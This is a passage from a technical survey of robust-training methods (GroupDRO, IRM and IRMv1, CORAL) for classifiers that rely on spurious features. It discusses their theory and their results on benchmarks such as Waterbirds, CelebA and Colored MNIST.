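Regularization alone does not help the minority, and ERM did worse with it on both datasets. ERM and GroupDRO lead to different networks only when the network cannot fit every training image, and a strong penalty or a short run prevents it from doing so. ERM minimizes the average loss, so it tends to make its errors in the smallest groups, where they raise the average least. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds *training* images was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for GroupDRO. After one pass through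 the data, it was 7.1% for ERM and 74.2% for GroupDRO.

The Waterbirds result under standard training fits this account less well. The ERM and GroupDRO networks both classified every training image correctly, yet GroupDRO's test accuracy on the worst group was 17 points higher. This could happen because perfect accuracy still leaves some loss to reduce, and because a difference that arises early in training can persist. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform alike in this regime, which is true of CelebA but not of Waterbirds.

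Zhai and colleagues explain why the tie should appear in the long run. Consider a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Infinitely many settings of the parameters fit the data. But every gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters, so training that starts at $\theta_0$ can only reach points of the form

$$\theta_0 + \sum_i c_i x_i .$$

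If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such point fits every label. Group weights change the path training takes to that point, but training still ends there, even when the weights vary during training as they do in GroupDRO. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this by training linear models on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed upweighting and GroupDRO all ended with the same parameters.

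The proof extends to very wide neural networks trained with the squared loss, where the predictions of GroupDRO and ERM converge as the width grows. Adding a weak penalty makes little difference. If the training loss still ends below some small $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of ERM by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the six-digit example, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10. *Contextures* (2025), which restates the argument, notes that deleting examples, as in subsampling, would change the solution. The theory assumes linear or extremely wide models and endless training, so real networks may behave differently, as the Waterbirds figures suggest.

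A later experiment also suggests that GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy depends on the training regime. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), which introduced the PDE method, reran GroupDRO on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with the original learning rate of 0.00001 and a penalty of 1.0, but 77.3% with a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.01. Average accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.1%. Because both settings changed, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the penalty.

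GroupDRO is easy to underrate because it depends on strong regularization. A penalty of 1.0 is 10,000 times the usual value for a ResNet-50, so an ordinary hyperparameter search may never try it. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) reports GroupDRO results far below the original ones on Waterbirds and CelebA, and attributes the shortfall to an incomplete search.

Even a well-regularized GroupDRO network may keep information about the background. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) plotted networks' features in two dimensions and found that images clustered by background under both GroupDRO and ERM. Such plots can distort distances, but the finding is plausible because GroupDRO's objective only requires a low loss in every group, which a network can achieve by giving the background little influence on its final decision.

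### Adjusting for group size

Regularization narrows the gap between training and test performance, but not equally for all groups. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and only 1.0 point below for the largest. Groups with equal training losses therefore end up with different test losses.

Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

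$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$ and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. The square root follows the form of standard bounds on generalization error, but the term is a rule of thumb that depends only on a group's size, not on how varied or difficult its images are. The added term does not depend on $\theta$, so it does not change each group's gradient and affects training through the weights $q$. In ERM it would have no effect, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

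The best value for Waterbirds was $C = 2$, which gives these adjustments:

| Group | Training images | $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0.267 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0.147 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.062 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.034 |

The adjusted losses are equal when the training loss on waterbirds on land is 0.233 lower than the loss on landbirds on land. Worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. CelebA's smallest group has 1,387 images, so with the same $C$ the adjustments for the smallest and largest groups would differ by only 0.046. The gap between training and test accuracy also varied less across CelebA's groups.

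The adjustment matters more as a group shrinks, because $1/\sqrt{n}$ changes fastest when $n$ is small. In the pet example, with 50 images in each minority group and 450 in each majority group, $C = 2$ requires the minority loss to be 0.19 lower than the majority loss. At $p = 1\%$, each minority group has 5 images and the required difference is 0.80. The majority loss would then have to be at least 0.80, which is higher than the logistic loss of 0.69 for a classifier that gives both labels a probability of one half. Nearly all the weight would go to the ten minority images. A value of $C$ that suits one minority share can therefore be far too large for another. Sagawa and colleagues saw a milder form of this on Waterbirds, where $C = 4$ improved the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

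No adjustment can make up for the lack of variety in a handful of images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied GroupDRO, including the group adjustment, with only 8 of 800 training images in each minority group. On two versions of the blond-hair task, worst-group accuracy rose only from 38.2% to 39.4% and from 40.6% to 43.0%. The test was also hard because they started from networks that ERM had already trained, most of which fitted every training image, so little loss was left for GroupDRO to reduce.

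### Does it beat fixed upweighting?

Fixed upweighting is simpler than GroupDRO because its weights never change. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the GroupDRO solution also minimizes the weighted average loss for some fixed set of weights. These weights may differ from the usual ones, which are inversely proportional to group size, and finding them requires solving the GroupDRO problem first.

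For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two data points and a loss curve for each. The best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Three candidate models with the following losses behave in the same way:

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
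| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If model A has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, model B has losses of 1 and 0, and model C has a loss of 0.6 on both, GroupDRO selects C because its worst-group loss is the lowest. Minimizing a weighted average with fixed weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to 1 never selects C. The weighted losses are $w_2$ for A, $w_1$ for B and 0.6 for C, and the smaller of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is at most 0.5. If the losses were convex in the model parameters, GroupDRO wouldn't select C either, because the model halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both groups.

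The example shows that the two objectives can have different minima. Experiments are needed to tell whether the minima differ in a real network and whether gradient descent would find them. Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods over a grid of penalties, stopping each run at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. For upweighting, they sampled from every group with equal probability. The standard errors in brackets reflect the limited number of test images.

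| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 63.7% (1.9) | 97.0% |
| | Upweighting | 88.0% (1.3) | 95.1% |
| | GroupDRO | 91.4% (1.1) | 93.5% |
| CelebA | ERM | 47.8% (3.7) | 94.9% |
| | Upweighting | 83.3% (2.8) | 92.9% |
| | GroupDRO | 88.9% (2.3) | 92.9% |

Most of the improvement over ERM comes from balancing the groups. GroupDRO adds a further 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA. If the errors were independent, the uncertainties on these gains would be about 1.7 and 3.6 points, so the evidence for a gain is borderline on Waterbirds and weaker on CelebA. The error estimates also leave out variation between training runs.

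The group adjustment gave GroupDRO another advantage in this comparison. Sagawa and colleagues tuned it at only one penalty strength per dataset, but they still tried six values of $C$. In their earlier test, the adjustment added 5.9 points on Waterbirds, more than GroupDRO's whole lead over upweighting there. The lead may therefore come more from extra emphasis on the smallest groups, which a tuned fixed weight could also provide, than from weights that respond to the loss. Later studies found that well-tuned balancing matches GroupDRO.

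GroupDRO had its clearest advantage on MultiNLI, a text task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on the worst group was 77.7%, against 64.8% for upweighting and 66.4% for ERM. Some groups were harder to fit for reasons unrelated to their size, and weights based on size alone put too much emphasis on the rarest group.

Weighting groups by their loss can also backfire, because a group's loss may be high for reasons training cannot fix. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) describes a test with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, in which 20% of the class labels in one large group were wrong. The model was too simple to memorize the errors, so that group always had the highest loss. GroupDRO ended up training only on that group and neglected the small group, whose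 labels were correct. Fixed upweighting would have kept a third of the weight on each group.

### What happens when group labels are wrong or missing

GroupDRO requires a group label for every training image, but not for the images it classifies later. Someone must therefore identify the spurious attribute in advance and label it throughout the training set. For CelebA, this requires 162,770 gender labels. The validation images also need labels if they are used to choose $C$, the penalty and the stopping point.

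GroupDRO can help the worst group even when the labels don't describe exactly the right attribute. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Combined with the two hair colours, these attributes made 64 groups. GroupDRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups. ERM with the same strong penalty reached 37.8%.

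This tolerance is not guaranteed in general. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) finds that if training treats mislabelled groups as correct, a constraint satisfied on those groups may fail on the true ones. If the error rate in each group has a known upper limit, training can instead guard against every distribution within that distance of the labelled groups, which guarantees that the constraint holds on the true groups. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, found a similar sensitivity in methods that retrain only a network's last layer on balanced groups. Their own method, which uses no group labels, outperformed these methods when just 5% of the labels were wrong.

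Delzer and Bender compared GroupDRO using true group labels with GroupDRO using labels estimated by SpRAy, which clusters images by the features that influenced the classifier's decision. In the artificial "Squares" task, the brightness of a small square determines the label and the brightness of the background is spurious. In the smiling task, the spurious feature is a watermark. In the tumour task, it is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals, and in the follicle task, it is the size of an ovarian follicle, which is linked to its stage of growth. All figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

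| Task | Before GroupDRO | True group labels | Estimated group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minority groups | 1.8 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Squares, one minority group | 12.0 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| Smiling, two minority groups | 7.3 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| Tumours, one minority group | 42.1 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 59.3 |

On Squares, the estimated labels were almost perfect and the results hardly changed. On the tumour images, where about a third of the estimated labels for healthy tissue were wrong, the entire gain disappeared. On the smiling task, however, GroupDRO did much better with poor labels than with true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to model selection, since the validation sets (except for follicles) held only two images from each minority group. The same weakness affects the other results, so the tumour result suggests that label errors can do harm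 but doesn't reliably measure how much. For the blond-hair task, SpRAy produced no usable labels.

GroupDRO can do worse than ERM when most group labels are missing. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, kept about 10% of the group labels and trained GroupDRO on the labelled images alone. Minority accuracy fell from 83% to 44% on Waterbirds and from 80% to 40% on CelebA. ERM, which could use all the images, scored 60% and 45%. Much of the loss must come from discarding 90% of the data, which left 5 images in the smallest Waterbirds group.

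Worst-off DRO keeps the images that lack group labels and assigns them to groups in the least favourable way consistent with the estimated group sizes. With high probability, its objective is at least as large as GroupDRO's objective with the true group labels, so lowering it also limits the true worst-group loss. Assuming the least favourable assignment reduces the gains, however. Minority accuracy was 65% on Waterbirds and 49% on CelebA, only slightly above ERM.

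Predicting the missing labels has worked much better on these datasets. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, Ghosal and Li (2023) trained a second network on a small labelled set to recognize the spurious attribute. They gave each training image a probability of belonging to each group, so a picture with both land and water in the background could count partly toward two groups. Their method scored 91.0% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 90.0% in CelebA, using group labels only from the validation set. They list 90.7% and 88.7% for GroupDRO with full labels, so the differences are within the margin of error. These GroupDRO values are typical; *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists 90.6% and 89.3%. With only 5% of the validation labels (988 images for CelebA), Ghosal and Li's method still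 reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA.

A few hundred labels can therefore replace many thousands when the attribute is as easy to recognize as a background or a person's gender. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) goes further and infers the groups without prior knowledge of them. Lokhande and colleagues avoid predicting attributes because people may have chosen to withhold one, such as race or gender, and guessing it can violate their privacy or label them wrongly.

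## How does IRM look for stable features, and why does it often gain little?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs to know which domain each image came from but, unlike GroupDRO, does not need group labels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) with an example about cows and camels. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network can learn to classify images by landscape and then misclassify a cow on a beach.

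Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other. The link between grass and cows varies by country, whereas the shape of a cow is an equally good sign of a cow everywhere. IRM uses this difference to separate core features from spurious ones. The usual practice of shuffling all the data together before training discards the difference.

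### Invariant predictors

Think of a network as two parts: a representation $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Let $R^e$ be the risk in domain $e$. The representation *elicits an invariant predictor* if one classifier is optimal in every domain at once:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all domains } e .$$

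With the squared or logistic loss, the best classifier depends only on the average label for each value of the features, so the condition holds when that average is the same in every domain.

The two photograph albums from earlier, in which 5% and 20% of the pictures break the pattern, show what this condition rules out. Suppose each album has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the animal's shape indicates the right label 90% of the time.

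- An indoor picture shows a cat with probability 95% in the first album and 80% in the second, so the background is not invariant.
- A cat-like shape means a cat with probability 90% in both albums, so the shape is invariant.
- The two features together are not invariant. When they disagree, the odds in favour of the shape are 0.47 in the first album and 2.25 in the second, so the best classifier follows the background in one and the shape in the other.

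Whether a feature meets IRM's condition depends on how the domains are chosen. If we sorted the pictures by place instead of by album, and cats made up 90% of the indoor pictures and 10% of the outdoor ones, a cat-like shape would mean a cat with probability 98.8% indoors but only 50% outdoors, so even the shape would fail the condition. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural difficulty for IRM when class proportions differ between domains and the features are effects of the label.

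### From the two-level problem to IRMv1

A representation that discards everything also elicits an invariant predictor, namely a constant guess. IRM therefore combines the invariance condition with a low total risk:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for all } e .$$

The sum is the ERM objective with the domains weighted equally, and the constraint removes predictors that depend on unstable features. The problem has two levels because $\Phi$ changes during training, and checking the constraint for each $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier in every domain. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide in general whether a non-trivial invariant predictor exists,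 even for linear predictors and two domains.

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ produces the final score and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The first term is the ordinary loss. The gradient in the second term measures how the loss in one domain would change if all its scores were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when no rescaling would lower that loss. Squaring it prevents overconfidence in one domain from cancelling underconfidence in another. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily violations of invariance are penalized, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM. The multiplier must stay fixed because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making $\Phi$ smaller and $w$ larger, without changing any prediction.

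### A regression example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The task is to predict $Y$. Its cause is $X_1$, while $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ and plays the part of the spurious feature. There are two training domains, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Least-squares regression in each domain gives these coefficients:

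| Inputs | Coefficient | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | on $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | on $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | on $X_1$ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| | on $X_2$ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

The coefficient on the true cause, $X_1$, is 1 only when the regression leaves out $X_2$. Both inputs are noisy readings of $Y$, with error variances of $\sigma^2$ for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$. The best combination weights each reading in proportion to its precision (the inverse of its error variance), so the weights are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. Because these weights change with $\sigma^2$, only the regression on $X_1$ alone is both invariant and useful.

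ERM on equal amounts of data from the two domains gives coefficients of 0.0625 on $X_1$ and 0.9375 on $X_2$. Its mean squared error in the first domain is 0.92, compared with 10 for the invariant rule $\hat Y = X_1$, so the invariant rule predicts much worse as long as conditions stay the same. In a new domain with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the invariant rule has an error of 0.1 and the ERM rule 0.88. If a fault fixed $X_2$ at one million, the ERM rule would be wrong by more than 900,000 and the invariant rule would be unaffected. Minimizing the worst domain's loss, as GroupDRO would if the domains served as its groups, does not find the invariant rule either, because any weighting of these two domains puts a coefficient between 0.909 and 0.952 on $X_2$.

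The example also shows why the domains must differ. For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, the IRMv1 gradient is zero in a domain exactly when

$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)\big] = b^2 .$$

Many pairs $(a,b)$ satisfy this constraint for one value of $\sigma^2$. A pair can satisfy it for two different values only if $b = 0$, which leaves $a = 1$ or the useless $a = 0$. If both domains had $\sigma^2 = 10$, $a = 0.091$ and $b = 0.909$ would satisfy the constraint with far lower error than $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and IRM would return the same answer as ERM.

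At the pooled ERM solution, the gradients are $+0.59$ in the first domain and $-0.59$ in the second. They cancel in the total loss, so ERM stops there, but the IRMv1 penalty adds their squares, which don't cancel. However, the ERM rule's errors in the two domains add up to 1.9, compared with 30 for the invariant rule, so the ERM rule has the lower IRMv1 objective unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 41.

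### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on images with Colored MNIST, a two-class task made from handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for 5–9, but they flipped it at random in 25% of the images. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the final label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs:

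| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

A classifier that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, close to ERM's results. IRMv1 scored 17 points lower than ERM in training but came within about 6 points of the colour-blind network in the test. The comparison favoured IRMv1, because its hyperparameters were chosen using accuracy on the test domain, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, and IRM depends heavily on how hyperparameters are chosen.

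The design depends on label noise, which makes colour a better guide to the label than shape in the training data. ERM therefore fails because the spurious feature adds information, which it does not do in Waterbirds and CelebA. Arjovsky and colleagues expected ERM to be especially useful when there is data from enough domains and some classifier makes no errors.

### How many domains does IRM need?

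Two domains were enough for Colored MNIST, where colour is the only spurious feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked what happens with more. In their model, a label $y = \pm 1$ produces invariant features $z_c$ and $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I).$$

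Only the mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ vary between domains. The image is a function of all the features, and the features can in principle be recovered from the image. Each domain has unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

If that function is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ domains, except in degenerate cases. With $d_e$ or fewer domains and linearly independent means, the lowest-risk solution uses environmental features.

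For example, greenness and brightness could be two environmental features, each with variance 1. Suppose their means for the positive class are $(2,1)$ in the first domain and $(1,2)$ in the second. Neither feature is stable on its own, but their sum has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2 in both domains. The same classifier on the sum is optimal in both, so IRM's constraint does not rule it out. In a third domain with means $(1,1)$, the sum would have a mean of 2 and would no longer be stable, and no other combination of the two features would be stable across all three domains. Photographs probably have many more environmental features than datasets have domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with too few domains, a predictor that uses *only* environmental features can satisfy the constraint and, if those features are informative enough, make fewer training errors than the best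 invariant predictor.

Arjovsky and colleagues had given a sufficient condition for the linear case, which requires roughly $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently varied domains for inputs of dimension $d$ and a representation of rank $r$. They called this pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments, and they left the non-linear case open.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for the non-linear case is more discouraging. They construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features on images near the training domains and behaves like ERM everywhere else. It uses the environmental features on so few training images that its IRMv1 penalty is exponentially small in $d_e$, the number of those features. With $d_e = 100$ and one choice of the constants, it uses them on at most 4 in a million training images. On a test domain far from all the training domains, the predictor matches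 ERM on almost every image. If the correlation is also strongly reversed there, its error rate can exceed 97%.

This theorem proves that a bad solution with a low penalty exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. It also requires a test domain far from the training domains, so it is more relevant to domain generalization than to subpopulation shift. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM or distributionally robust training to do as well as IRM when the training domains cover the range of possible domains. ERM's results on Waterbirds show that this is too optimistic for ERM when some groups are rare.

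### What the penalty overlooks

IRMv1 can fail even with enough domains and unlimited data, because its penalty depends only on whether rescaling the classifier's scores would lower the loss, while the full IRM problem considers any change to the classifier. Kamath and colleagues studied this gap in a version of Colored MNIST with only two binary inputs, the digit class and the colour. With the original noise levels, IRMv1 still selects the digit. They then changed the noise so that the digit disagreed with the label 10% of the time in both training domains, and the colour disagreed with it 20% of the time in one domain and 25% in the other.

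Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and the table gives each predictor's output when the digit indicates $+1$. In the test domain, the colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time. The loss is half the squared error.

| Predictor | Output, colour agrees | Output, colour disagrees | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the rescaling check | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

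The rescaling check made the model depend on colour more than it did under ERM. When digit and colour agree, the true average label is 0.95 in the first domain and 0.93 in the second, so the model's output of 0.96 is too high in both. When they disagree, the average is 0.38 in the first domain and 0.50 in the second, so the model's output of 0.29 is too low in both. The two errors cancel within each domain, so rescaling all the outputs together would not reduce the loss.

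All three predictors follow the digit, so they have the same accuracy here and differ only in confidence. With the squared loss, the failure occurs whenever the digit predicts the wrong label less than 14.6% of the time, provided that the colour is reliable enough in training, and adding more such domains does not help. This range includes tasks with a highly reliable core feature but excludes Colored MNIST, where the digit is wrong 25% of the time. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with the new noise levels, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so IRMv1 lost the advantage it had on the original task.

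Solving the full IRM problem can still produce the wrong predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant predictors, one of which has a lower loss in every training domain but a higher loss in the worst possible test domain. IRM selects by training loss, so it picks that predictor.

Sampling noise also causes trouble. In a finite dataset, even a stable feature has a slightly different correlation with the label in each domain, so the exact constraint may rule out everything except the constant guess. Kamath and colleagues took three domains in which the digit gave the wrong label 25% of the time and changed the error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with equally small changes to the colour. IRM with the rescaling check then returned a predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 tolerated the changes at a moderate $\lambda$, but at large values of $\lambda$ it abruptly collapsed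 to the same zero predictor.

### Replies and repaired versions

One modification to IRM requires only approximate invariance. Kamath and colleagues describe an analysis by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) that bounds how many samples an approximate version of the rescaling check needs. Another modification, for tasks where the core feature determines the label, adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the features carry (*DeconDTN-Toolkit*, 2026). According to the toolkit, sample size and the prevalence and strength of the spurious correlation limit IRM's advantage in practice.

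*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) turns $\lambda$ into a Lagrange multiplier. One part of the algorithm raises $\lambda$ to strengthen the penalty, while the other lowers the total objective. This version outperformed its fixed-penalty predecessor in most of the paper's experiments. *ProME* (2026) uses the IRM penalty as one stage of a longer procedure. It assigns the training images to domains without group labels, trains a representation with the penalty, refits the last layer, and selects the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

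The strongest recent evidence in IRMv1's favour comes from text. Grunenwald and colleagues planted shortcuts in three datasets in three ways, with at least 70,000 training examples each, and reversed the shortcuts at test time. They trained only a linear layer on a frozen language model. IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 points, but lost 2 to 12 points on data that resembled the training set. When the shortcuts were equally strong in both domains, there was no difference for IRMv1 to detect, and it reduced to ERM.

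These conditions favour IRM, and Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on reversed shortcuts. Their tuning runs are also less uniform than the main results. When a hidden common cause produced the shortcut, ERM did better in all twelve settings. On news topics with a planted token that depended on the label, adding 20% label noise cut ERM's accuracy from 81% to 41%, while IRMv1's accuracy at $\lambda = 100$ rose from 73% to 80%. IRMv1 did better than ERM on that task only when noise made the core feature less reliable.

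Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, now accepts in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for an advantage over ERM "was limited". He gives two reasons: a class label carries too little information to identify stable mechanisms, and IRM's two-level optimization problem is so hard that researchers had to approximate it. He still defends invariance as a principle and proposes looking for it in the longer answers of language models.

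### With a few dozen minority images

In the pet photographs, these problems grow as the minority shrinks. Suppose two albums each have 1,000 pictures, half of cats and half of dogs, and the second has three times as many pattern-breaking pictures as the first. One classifier uses only the background, and another uses only the shape and is right 90% of the time in both albums. Each gives the scores that minimize its total logistic loss. The last column shows how large $\lambda$ must be for the shape classifier to have the lower IRMv1 objective.

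| Minority pictures in the two albums | IRMv1 penalty of the background classifier, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 75 | 0.0108 | 23 |
| 10 and 30 | 0.0030 | 150 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.0002 | 2,500 |

With fewer exceptions, the background classifier has a lower loss and a much lower penalty, so $\lambda$ has to be much larger for IRM to prefer the shape classifier. But a large $\lambda$ also magnifies sampling noise. In albums of 1,000 pictures, the shape classifier's accuracy varies by about one percentage point by chance, which gives it an average penalty of 0.0009. That is well below the background classifier's penalty with 10 and 30 exceptions, but about four times the background classifier's penalty with 2 and 6, where raising $\lambda$ would usually favour the background.

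A deep network can also memorize a few dozen exceptions. Once it fits every training picture with high confidence, the gradient that IRMv1 penalizes vanishes, as GroupDRO's gradients do, even if the network uses the background to classify all the other pictures. Strong regularization could prevent this, but the differences between the albums would be just as hard to measure. With so few minority images, IRM should therefore score close to ERM on the minority groups when $\lambda$ is moderate, and it may drift toward a constant guess when $\lambda$ is very large. Experiments on cats and dogs can test this prediction.

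## What do CORAL and CDANN align, and when does alignment do harm?

CORAL and CDANN need the same domain labels as IRM, but they compare the features directly and train the network to make the feature distributions similar across domains. The idea is that features with the same distribution in every domain cannot carry much information about the background. This works badly when the domains contain different proportions of cats and dogs, because the distribution of animal shapes then also differs between domains.

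### CORAL's penalty

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, designed the method for *domain adaptation*, where the training data include labelled images from one domain and unlabelled images from the domain where the classifier will be used. If a network computes $d$ features per image, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the covariance matrices of those features in the two domains, the penalty is

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_1 - C_2\|_F^2 ,$$

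where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Training minimizes the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. The penalty is useless alone, because a network could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same features. Sun and Saenko chose $\lambda$ so that the two terms were about equal at the end of training. On photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources, the penalty raised average accuracy on the unlabelled source from 70.1% to 72.1%.

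Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a software package for comparing methods that train on several domains. Its version of CORAL compares the labelled training domains with one another, and it matches the means $\mu$ of the features as well as their covariances. For two domains, the objective has the form

$$R^1 + R^2 + \lambda\left[\frac{1}{d}\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \frac{1}{d^2}\|C_1-C_2\|_F^2\right].$$

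Matching the means makes a large difference for the pet photographs. Suppose the domains are indoor and outdoor pictures, cats and dogs are equally common overall, and $p = 6\%$. Then 94% of the indoor pictures and 6% of the outdoor ones show cats. A shape feature that is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs has a mean of 0.88 indoors and $-0.88$ outdoors, but its variance is 0.23 in both domains. A background feature that is $+1$ indoors and $-1$ outdoors has a variance of zero in both. The original penalty would therefore be zero for both features.

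The mean term penalizes the background and the shape almost equally. The squared difference between the domain means is 4 for the background and 3.1 for the shape, and the shape's value rises to 3.8 at $p = 1\%$. As the minority gets rarer, the penalty distinguishes less between the core feature and the spurious one.

### Identical features force errors

If a network's features have exactly the same distribution indoors and outdoors, a classifier that uses only those features must predict "cat" for the same fraction $q$ of pictures in both domains. Since cats appear in 94% of the indoor pictures and 6% of the outdoor ones, at least $|0.94 - q|$ of the indoor predictions and $|q - 0.06|$ of the outdoor predictions are wrong. These add up to at least 0.88 for any $q$, so the average error over the two domains is at least 44%. In general, if the minority class makes up a share $p$ of each domain,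 the average error is at least $50\% - p$.

A classifier that uses only the animal's shape and has an average error of 10% would answer "cat" for 85% of indoor pictures and 15% of outdoor ones. Exact alignment rules out this classifier because the two rates differ.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a more general bound. Let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the error rates in the two domains, and let $d_{JS}$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the label distributions $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are at least as far apart as the feature distributions $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, then

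$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_1,Y_2) - d_{JS}(Z_1,Z_2)\big)^2 .$$

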